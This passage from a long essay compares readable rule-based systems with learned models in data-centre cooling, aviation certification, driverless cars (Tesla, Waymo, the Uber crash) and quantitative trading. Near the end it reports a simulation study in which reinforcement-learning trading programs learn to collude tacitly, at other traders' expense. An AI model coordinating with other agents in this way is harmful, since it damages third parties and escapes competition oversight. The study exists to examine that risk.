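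In 2017 Tariq Samad reported a survey of 23 members of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. All of them said PID control had a high impact in industry. 78% said the same of model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the plant to plan its next few moves, and 17% said so of adaptive control. The survey recorded the opinions of a small group of experts rather than how many machines used each method, but it suggests that engineers readily adopted a more complicated method when they could still examine the model behind it.

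Google's data centres are one of the best-known exceptions. From 2016, neural networks from its sister company DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and people applied them. In 2018 Google let a newer system control the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chooses the combination with the lowest predicted use within a set of safety limits. Google reported energy savings of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months.

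The system discards actions when its networks' predictions are too uncertain. It checks the rest against limits the operators have set, and the local control system checks them again before carrying them out. Operators can take over at any time, and if the connection fails, the cooling returns to ordinary written rules. These safeguards suit a building that warms up over minutes. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its tail began to oscillate, so a similar handover in an aircraft would have to be automatic and almost immediate.

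### Rules for learned components

Aviation regulators are now writing guidance for learned models, starting with those that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes these from models that keep learning in use, and proposes to begin with low-risk applications. Detailed guidance for machine learning, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2024, excludes systems that learn during operation. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and took comments until February 2026.

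EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will work, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the aircraft stays within them. It also asks for explanations suited to the people who use or investigate the system, but it doesn't require that a person be able to read every step of the model. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for developing learned components.

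A fixed network that recognises a runway in camera images could fit this approach, especially if a conventional system checks its output. The network on NASA's F-15 would not, because it was designed to change its behaviour after unanticipated damage.

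## Driverless cars: from written driving rules to learned driving

Companies already let neural networks steer cars on public roads, while aviation regulators are still deciding how to certify much more limited networks. Early driverless cars combined networks with driving rules that engineers wrote. Since about 2023, Tesla and Waymo have moved to learned driving, but they disagree about how much of the system people should be able to read.

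### Modules or one network

A *modular* design divides driving among separate programs. Perception software finds and labels objects, prediction software estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller works the steering and brakes. Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles, worked this way, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020).

Engineers traditionally wrote much of the planner by hand, often by giving each possible path a penalty score and having the car take the path with the lowest. If driving through a deep puddle adds 4 points and crossing into the oncoming lane adds 10, the car drives through the puddle. An engineer who wants the car to go around it can cut the lane penalty to 3, but then the car may also cross the line on a blind bend. She can require the road ahead to be clear for 100 metres, but then she has to define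 "clear". Anyone can read each rule, but the list keeps growing as engineers add exceptions.

In an *end-to-end* design, a single network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a network from 1989 that steered a vehicle along roads. It had 1,217 inputs, mostly from a camera and a laser range finder, connected through 29 hidden units to 46 outputs, which gives it about 36,600 weights.

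Modules make faults easier to trace. If a modular car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether the perception software read the light as green or the planner ignored a red one. But modules discard information. A human driver who sees a cyclist glance over her shoulder can tell she is about to turn, but perception software may reduce her to a labelled box with a speed and lose the glance. Mistakes also carry forward, so if the software misreads a traffic light, every later step relies on that error.

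### Why Tesla gave up its written planner

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that a human driver must supervise. In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that", as InsideEVs reported. Version 12 took over city driving in early 2024, but highway driving still used written commands until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

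Version 11 was not very transparent either. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in a 2023 conference keynote that the company already used neural networks to identify lanes, moving objects and occupied space. Version 12 mainly removed the written driving rules that used the networks' results.

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said Tesla had kept a modular design because it was "so much easier to debug". But the engineers couldn't write down what people want from a driver. How early to brake, for example, depends on speed, comfort and the situation. The puddle described above is one of Elluswamy's examples. He also said that passing results from perception to planning lost information, especially about uncertainty, and that a single network takes a predictable time to reach each decision.

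These reasons are plausible, but Elluswamy supported them with videos that Tesla had chosen, not with measurements. One video shows a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In drivers' reports collected by an independent website and cited by Fortune, the distance between critical interventions in cities rose from 21 miles to 40 with a newer version. But volunteers supplied the data, and both versions used end-to-end driving in cities, so the figures don't measure what Tesla gained by deleting the code.

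### What Waymo kept

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It has moved away from building its driving system out of many small modules. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Digital's engineers had similar trouble maintaining XCON's 6,200 rules.

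Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the two extremes:

1. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and produces a list of objects.
2. A second network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead.
3. A third uses both results to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.
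4. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

Waymo's system is also end-to-end in the sense that training adjusts its networks together. But Waymo kept the lists of objects and road features because people and programs can check them. For example, an engineer can replay a drive and see whether the list included every pedestrian. The separate layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave a practical reason for this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): even the best models hallucinate, and a car can't start over after a mistake.

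Only parts of this design are transparent. The third network receives long strings of learned numbers as well as the object list, so a correct list doesn't explain why the network chose a particular path. Waymo also describes the checking layer as AI-based, so people may not be able to read all its checks either.

Engineers can also get readable results from Tesla's network, such as marked objects and traffic lights or a decision explained in words. But Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the car, and a network may describe a red light correctly without that description affecting the brakes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that both sides exaggerate their differences, partly for marketing. This is probably right about the networks, but Waymo's engineers can test its readable lists separately.

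Making a driving network easier to understand need not make it drive worse. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a network trained to learn more varied and interpretable features committed fewer traffic violations than the network it was based on. However, the tests took place in a simulator, and the training made the network's steps only somewhat easier to understand.

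### Uber's written delay

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had a modular design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what its software did:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
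| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a bicycle would follow its lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

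When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, another written rule made the car wait one second before braking hard. Engineers had added the delay because they worried about false alarms, and it gave the software time to check the danger or the human operator time to take over. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car only slowed gently and sounded an alert, because the engineers had not allowed hard braking just to make a collision less severe.

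The discarded positions probably mattered more than the delay, which is the best-known part of the case. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's braking limits. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer stop in time within those limits. The operator could also have prevented the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for removing the second operator from each car.

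This was largely a failure of a transparent method. Investigators could state which rules had gone wrong, although the label "vehicle" doesn't explain why the perception software mistook a woman with a bicycle for one. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it relabels the object, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that, by its own calculation, the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that Uber repaired the known fault, but anyone reading the old rules could have found that fault before the crash, and apparently nobody at Uber did.

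### Stop signs and red lights at Tesla

In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a hand-coded feature let them roll slowly through stop signs when the junction seemed clear. Tesla fixed the problem by switching the feature off.

In Musk's August 2023 demonstration of version 12, the car again slowed down at a stop sign without halting. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop completely, according to InsideEVs. At that rate, 10,000 recordings of stop signs would contain only about 50 complete stops, and a network that learns from human drivers will learn not to stop completely either. Rolling stops were no longer a separate feature that Tesla could switch off, so it had to change what the network learned.

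The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has examined both of Tesla's designs. A recall in February 2023 covered about 363,000 cars with the older software, which could run stop signs or go straight from turn-only lanes. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. All four crashes happened while at least the highway software still used written commands, so they are weak evidence against end-to-end driving.

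An investigation in October 2025 is more relevant. The Xinhua report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) says the investigation covered 2.88 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

NHTSA noted that several cars had run a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Officials confirmed the fault was repeatable, and Tesla took action to correct it there. This shows that engineers can reproduce and repair a fault in an opaque system without knowing its cause. But if they don't know why the cars ran the light, they have less reason to expect the repair to work at other junctions.

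According to Elluswamy, Tesla's engineers test a repair by running the newest network through a scene from an old failure, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian. They can also add dangers, such as another car cutting across. These tests are useful, but the simulator that generates the scenes is itself a neural network, so engineers have to trust one opaque model when they test another.

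Repairs to ordinary software can also be inadequate. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. Four months later, after further crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether the new warnings worked.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis after they had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The software had reportedly failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. Waymo paused freeway rides and began updating the software.

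The problem came back after freeway rides resumed. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway rides in other states.

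Waymo then issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its taxis. It issued one after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo's federal filing contained no final repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police used hand signals. Three months earlier, Waymo had said that its Gemini-trained network helps its cars understand police hand signals.

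The recalls describe when the cars fail, but not which part of the system is responsible. Waymo's readable lists should help engineers find it. If the cones are missing from the list, perception failed, and if they are listed but the car drove past them, a later part of the system failed. But engineers who know which network failed may still not know how to correct it. The layer that checks each path could not be relied on to catch the mistake, since it can hardly enforce a closure that the rest of the system hasn't recognised.

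Waymo's testing may have a related weakness. The company uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving, and warns that without a good one the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo developed the Critic, the simulator and the driving software from the same underlying model. If that model is bad at recognising closed lanes, the Critic may miss the driving software's mistakes there. In this case, outsiders could tell that the first repair had failed without understanding the software, because they could see the cars among the cones.

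### Fewer injury crashes

Waymo's overall record is still good. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much better evidence than Tesla's videos.

Waymo chose the human comparison behind this figure, which has to account for the roads its cars use and for minor crashes that people never report. Deaths are also too rare to support a firm conclusion. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes over this distance. The figure also leaves out a drive through a construction zone that injures nobody, however dangerous it was for the workers. California could therefore reasonably ban the cars from freeways even if they are safer than human drivers overall.

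The figure also doesn't show that readable intermediate steps make cars safer. Waymo also uses lidar, detailed maps and carefully chosen service areas, any of which could explain much of the difference. Tesla publishes favourable crash figures for FSD, but a person supervises most of those miles and can prevent crashes. A fair test would compare two designs in the same cars, on the same roads, with nobody at the wheel, and no company has published one.

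### What regulators asked for

None of these regulators required a readable design. In an American recall, a manufacturer must fix a safety defect, but it may do so by deleting a written rule, retraining a network or keeping the cars off certain roads. When Uber's car killed Herzberg, there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing them. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. The NTSB recommended that companies submit safety assessments and that NHTSA evaluate them, but it didn't ask for a particular kind of software.

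California has barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways until the company proves that it has fixed the safety problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). The ban also covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing, so the company can't test its fixes on the state's freeways without a person in the car. The penalty was serious, but Waymo didn't return to a transparent method, since it kept the same kind of software on city streets.

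NHTSA has also begun to question Tesla's driverless cars. In September 2026 Tesla put a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data Tesla had used to certify that they met federal standards, including its decisions that some standards didn't apply. The next month the agency began to consider a petition, based on three videos, claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the cars' planner were written rather than learned, an engineer could look for the line of code that sets the speed limit.

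International rules also focus on evidence. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving. It would require a manufacturer to present a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities would examine the argument, audit the company and test the car, and the company would have to report problems once the cars were on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 likewise sets a performance standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Readable intermediate steps could help a company meet these requirements, but an end-to-end network could also meet them with enough evidence from tests.

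## Trading: from written rules to machine learning

Waymo needs permits before its cars can carry passengers in California, but a fund can use a new trading model as soon as its managers trust it with money. Many funds were still slow to adopt methods they couldn't explain, and some refuse even now, although trading seems ideal for opaque methods because each day's profit or loss gives the model a score. One reason is that luck affects the score so much that a bad model can look good for years.

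### Two averages and many weak signals

A well-known written rule compares two averages of a share's price. The trader buys when the average over a short period rises above the average over a longer one, and sells when it falls below. Traders often use 50 and 200 days, but this example uses three and six. A share closes at $104, $102, $100, $98, $99 and $103 on six successive days. The three-day average is $100 and the six-day average is $101, so the trader stays out. On the seventh day the share closes at $104. The three-day average is now $102 and the six-day average is still $101, so the trader buys.

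She could have worked out that morning that any closing price above $98 would lead her to buy. She also knows the rule assumes that a price that has begun to rise will probably keep rising, perhaps because investors react slowly to news or copy one another. And she can tell that it will lose money if the price swings up and down every few days, because she will keep buying after rises and selling after falls.

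A learned model can instead combine hundreds of signals that are nearly useless alone. Suppose each signal correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall on 51% of days. If the signals were independent, a majority vote of 101 of them would be right about 58% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 about 74%. Real signals overlap, like the trees in a random forest, so the gain is much smaller. Anyone can follow how a model that adds up five signals with fixed weights reaches a decision. But a neural network may also learn that one signal matters only when three others are low, and with thousands of such combinations nobody can say why it bought a particular share.

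### From pairs of shares to Renaissance

In the 1970s, building a wearable computer to beat roulette was a rite of passage for quants, people who bet or invest using mathematical models. A participant recalls in Advisor Perspectives (2025) that the quants had split into two groups by the middle of the decade. The physicists measured the wheel more precisely and calculated what it would do, while the statisticians used primitive machine learning to exploit patterns in the results.

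The statisticians' approach spread in the stock market in the 1980s. A group at Morgan Stanley traded pairs of similar companies whose share prices usually moved together. If one share normally costs $10 more than the other and the gap widens to $12, the trader sells the more expensive share and buys the cheaper one. If the gap returns to $10, she makes $2 on each pair. She can follow every step, but the rule doesn't explain why the gap should close, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule didn't explain why children shouldn't get the drug. If the gap has widened because one company is failing, she loses money.

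Jelinek recalled that in the mid-1980s he and Robert Mercer, a colleague in IBM's speech group, discussed on walks after lunch where else their statistical methods might work. They came up with translation and the stock market. In 1993 Mercer and Peter Brown left IBM for Renaissance Technologies, a very successful hedge fund that eventually employed at least ten former members of the group.

Jelinek had no idea whether Renaissance ever used IBM's speech recognition methods, and his former colleagues wouldn't tell him. Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so its profits aren't evidence that those methods beat the market or that an opaque model did better than a readable one.

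### Man AHL's model in quarantine

In about 2012, engineers at AHL, the computer-driven trading unit of the London company Man Group, built a system that found profitable strategies people had missed. It did very well in simulations, but the engineers couldn't explain its trades. Man Group usually moved its most promising ideas into real trading within weeks, but it kept this one in testing until 2014, according to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017). Luke Ellis, who later became chief executive, knew that big clients would want an explanation when the system lost their money. Anthony Ledford, who started the work, said in Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware* (2016) that his own colleagues often expected the technology to fail in tests.

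A portfolio manager, Nick Granger, then gave the system a little money to trade, and added more each time it made a profit. By 2015 it was producing about half the profits of one of Man Group's biggest funds, though it traded only a small part of the fund's assets. Engineers limited how much it could risk, people checked unusual trades before they went through, and an "autopsy tool" produced explanations of some decisions afterwards.

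Man Group's executives like to describe how the firm's trading system behaved in August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused a sudden sell-off. The system had bet on a fall. After American shares dropped about 3%, it began to buy, because earlier sell-offs of the same kind had ended in a recovery. Nobody had programmed it to look for dips. But anyone could have written the rule "buy after a sharp fall", so although the system saved people the work of finding the pattern, the episode doesn't show that the pattern was too complicated for them.

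The fund gained almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, nearly double the average for hedge funds. An index of 12 funds that used AI did slightly better than hedge funds as a whole, but it had failed to beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since 2011.

Martin Lueck, one of AHL's three founders, still won't use a model if he has "no idea why it took these positions". He told the Financial Times in 2026 that he wants a hypothesis about what a model is exploiting (*Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*). He left Man Group in 1995 partly to give investors more information about what drove the trading models, which outsiders then saw as a black box. AHL was known for following market trends, much as the rule with two averages does, so the models were opaque largely because of secrecy.

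### AQR changes its mind

Cliff Asness co-founded AQR, which built its business on written rules and managed $128 billion in 2025. The Risk.net article *AQR’s Cliff Asness* reports that he once told a conference he had reservations about machine learning where data are limited, and that AQR's younger and older quants disagreed about it.

AQR picks shares by *factors*, characteristics such as cheapness that have gone with higher returns in the past. It also has to decide how much weight to give each factor, and people may not do this well. In late 2019 Asness said it was time to put more weight on cheap shares, which then did much worse than shares in fast-growing companies during the pandemic. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that AQR had since begun using machine learning for part of this weighting. By April 2025 machine learning produced about a fifth of the trading signals in the firm's flagship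 multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

Asness told the Financial Times in 2025 that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines" and that its researchers sometimes couldn't explain the patterns the firm traded on. He admitted that the change had been easier because AQR was doing well, and would probably be harder to explain to investors in a bad period. Ellis had the same worry at Man Group. Neither firm's clients have yet shown publicly how they would react to a long run of losses that nobody can explain.

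### When traders prefer a simple model

Other firms turned down opaque models that had done well in tests. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on interviews with 182 people in the industry, 45 of whom used machine learning. A quant at a large British hedge fund said his team had once built its best model ever. It performed well on ten years of past data, but senior managers refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

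Managers wanted explanations partly so that they could judge the risks. One quant said that using a model is very risky if he doesn't know how it will behave under stress, and that this is why simple linear models will always be around. Crises like that of 2008 are too rare for a test set to show how a model will behave in one.

Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users also raised *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in past data that won't last. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless trading rules and keeps every one whose past profits had less than a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck, she will keep about 50. She can then reject rules that make no economic sense, such as buying oil companies on the third Tuesday of the month, but she can't do this if the model is opaque. Traders therefore have a better reason to prefer readable models than speech recognition engineers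 do, because a speech test set can contain millions of words and language changes slowly.

Kristian Bondo Hansen found in *The virtue of simplicity* (2020) that quants treat simplicity as a rule of thumb. They don't expect to account for every detail of a learned model, but they want to grasp its basic logic and be able to interpret its output. The trading firm Hudson River Trading writes that it would choose a linear model over a random forest if the two did equally well, because its systems have to be robust and easy to maintain. This preference doesn't settle which model a firm should choose when the forest does better. Hansen also heard a risk specialist at a conference explain why his team had run so few tests on a model: "because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

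Some firms use an opaque model and look for explanations afterwards. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) studies how one trading firm tried to explain the predictions of its deep neural network, and compares the relationship between staff and system to companionship between species.

Opacity also matters less when a person can check each output. A European clearing bank, which settles trades and lends to traders, used a neural network to detect unusual behaviour by its clients' trading programs. If a client normally made one trade a second and suddenly made 10,000, the bank's staff could phone to ask whether something had gone wrong. They didn't need to know how the network had detected the change, because the client could tell them whether it was a mistake.

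### 12,000 features and twelve months of data

Traders had long believed that complicated models predict markets badly because they learn too much noise. Economists have argued about this since 2020, when Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared methods on almost 30,000 American shares over 60 years. Neural networks did best. They explained only about 0.4% of the variation in monthly returns, but small advantages add up over thousands of shares. The researchers measured profits by the *Sharpe ratio*, a strategy's average return above the interest on cash divided by the volatility of that return. A portfolio that bought the shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against those with the lowest had a ratio of 1.35, more than double that of a leading strategy based on regression. Doron Avramov and colleagues later found that much of the profit from such models came from shares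 that are hard to trade, so real investors would have earned less.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, made a bolder claim. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected performance of a model keeps improving as it gets more complex, even when it has far more parameters than data points. They tested this on the American stock market as a whole:

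1. They took 15 standard predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices.
2. They multiplied the predictors by random weights, added up the results, and took the sine and cosine of the total. Repeating this 6,000 times gave 12,000 *features*.
3. They fitted a linear model of these features to as few as 12 months of returns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit 12 returns exactly, so they chose small ones. In some versions they added a penalty that shrank the coefficients further.
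4. They used the model's forecast for the next month to decide how much to invest.

From 1926 to 2020, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio about 0.47 higher than holding the market, and it reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions. Most of the models had larger forecasting errors than a constant forecast. Kelly and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that an investor can profit from forecasts that get the direction right and the size wrong.

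Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the 12,000 coefficients were doing. When a linear model has more features than data points, its forecast is a weighted average of the past returns it was fitted to. Each month's weight depends on how closely its predictors resemble the current ones. Dividends and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the last one, and recent returns get the most weight. When the predictors are jumping about, no past month looks very similar, and all the weights shrink. The model was therefore betting that recent rises would continue, and betting less in turbulent times. Nagel wrote down a simple rule that does much the same:

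forecast = 0.05 × (1/V) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂)/78

Here r₁ is last month's return, r₁₂ is the return 12 months ago, and V is the average variance of the predictors over the year. Before scaling by 0.05/V, a 6.5% rise last month adds 1 percentage point to the forecast, while the same rise 12 months ago adds 0.08 percentage points.

The simple rule did better than the complex model. For each, Nagel took the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain and divided it by the volatility of that extra return. The rule scored 0.388 and the model 0.255. When he controlled for the rule, about two-thirds of the model's extra return disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the gains came before the 1970s.

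His most convincing test used artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. The model still traded as if recent rises would continue, and lost money, whereas a model that had learned from this data would have traded on reversals. The model had never learned that momentum was profitable, but had been run on a market where momentum happened to be profitable.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions using different methods. In *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, Fallahgoul (2025) derived how much data such a model needs to learn reliably. According to Nagel, the results rule out learning complex relationships from samples this small. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that with a large penalty, the complex model's forecasts were 97.5% correlated with the average return over the past 12 months.

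In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Malamud and Kelly replied that the criticisms had "little bearing" on the original theory or findings, and distinguished a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) adds that when one model fails to find a predictable pattern, another might still find it, which is true, but an investor can't use it to choose a model.

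*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why counting parameters can mislead. In a model with 1,000 predictors, a huge penalty shrinks every coefficient almost to zero, so the model forecasts the average past return. It behaves as if it had one parameter, fewer than the 16 in an unpenalised model with 15 predictors. The paper found that neither the penalised nor the unpenalised complex model beat that average, and that models given randomly reshuffled predictors did about as well as those given the real ones.

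Complexity did little better in currency markets. *Virtue or Mirage?* (Kilic, 2026) tested the method on eight currencies. With the shortest run of data, the method did significantly better for only three currencies than assuming that exchange rates won't change, and only with the better of two sets of predictors.

In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) takes a middle position. He calculates a frontier that depends on the data's signal-to-noise ratio. The weaker the signal, the larger the penalty a complex model needs before it can beat a forecast of zero. If the signal weakens after the model goes into use, extra features increase the damage. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) also tries to reconcile the two camps, by arguing that a model can start from a huge set of candidate factors and still rely on only a few.

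For timing the whole market with a year of data, Nagel and the other critics have the better case, because a one-line rule did at least as well. That result would also follow from Rudin's argument about noisy problems. The 2020 results for individual shares are harder to dismiss, because those networks learned from millions of monthly observations instead of twelve. Kelly also works for AQR, which was raising money for machine-learning strategies in 2025. His proofs don't depend on his employer, but an investor should want results from people who aren't selling such strategies.

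Nagel's analysis also shows that an opaque model can sometimes be understood. Because the model was linear, he could derive that it amounted to a bet on momentum, which nobody could have recognised by reading its 12,000 coefficients. Deep neural networks seldom allow such a tidy derivation.

### August 2007

Between 7 and 9 August 2007, many quant funds lost heavily while the overall market barely moved. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT couldn't see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple written rule that buys the previous day's losers and sells its winners. The rule lost nearly 7% over those three days and regained almost 6% the next day.

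A large fund had probably needed cash and sold its holdings quickly. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and those funds then sold too. Because they had borrowed to enlarge their bets, small price changes caused large losses. A one-line rule reproduces the pattern, so the strategies didn't need to be learned or complicated for this to happen. Secrecy contributed, because no fund could see how many others held the same shares.

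### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Procter & Gamble fell almost 40%, and some shares briefly traded at a penny. The American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the start of the collapse to an investment company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

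The company's program followed a simple rule, selling at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sold 900. But when prices began to fall, high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. If this raised the volume to 50,000, the program sold 4,500, although there were hardly any new buyers. Anyone could read the rule, but its designers had wrongly assumed that high volume meant many willing buyers.

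Hansen and Borch note that the regulators' account is still in dispute. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Neither the regulators' account nor the prosecutors' case depends on a machine-learning model.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC, a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of Knight's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and didn't test the function again. When the market opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on the server without the new software, and that server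 kept sending orders. Knight made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Before trading began, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which turned on Power Peg there too. People had written all of this code and could have read it, but as with Uber's written delay, that didn't help because nobody had read the relevant part.

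### Altered settings at Two Sigma

In January 2025 the SEC took action against the quant firm Two Sigma. Two Sigma's staff had known since at least 2019 that many employees could change important settings in its trading models without permission, but the firm didn't fix this until August 2023. By then a researcher had altered more than a dozen models. Because of the changes, some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others lost $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Prosecutors charged the researcher with fraud in September 2025.

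The Two Sigma case probably involved learned models, because the firm uses machine learning widely. Opacity may have made the changes harder to notice from the trades alone. But the settings were ordinary stored numbers, and a log of who had changed them would have exposed the problem even if no one understood the models.

The best-known failures therefore came from written programs, crowded strategies and poor control over who could change a model. This is only weak evidence that learned models are safe, because they controlled little money in 2010 and firms rarely explain losses publicly if those losses don't attract a regulator's attention.

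### Programs that learn to collude

Trading programs that learn may also cause harm when every program works as intended. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several well-informed traders used *reinforcement learning*, meaning that each program tried different trades and came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, and made higher profits at the expense of everyone else.

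The researchers found two ways this could happen. In one, prices contained little noise, so a program that traded too aggressively moved the price noticeably. The others responded by trading aggressively too, which cut everyone's profits for a while, so each program learned to hold back.

When prices were very noisy, the programs learned by mistake to trade cautiously. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $4 on average and a cautious one earns $2. If the aggressive trade happens to lose $10 the first few times, the program gives it a low rating and seldom tries it again, so the rating stays too low. If all the programs make this mistake, they trade cautiously and share the higher profits that result.

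These programs were simple enough that a person could inspect their ratings for each trade, so the collusion didn't come from opacity. But an inspector would find no instruction to collude, and competition law usually requires an agreement between people. The evidence comes from a simulated market. *Algometrics* (2026) argues that real models trained on similar data might also coordinate unintentionally, but presents this as a reason to study the problem rather than a finding.

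### Limits, kill switches and source code

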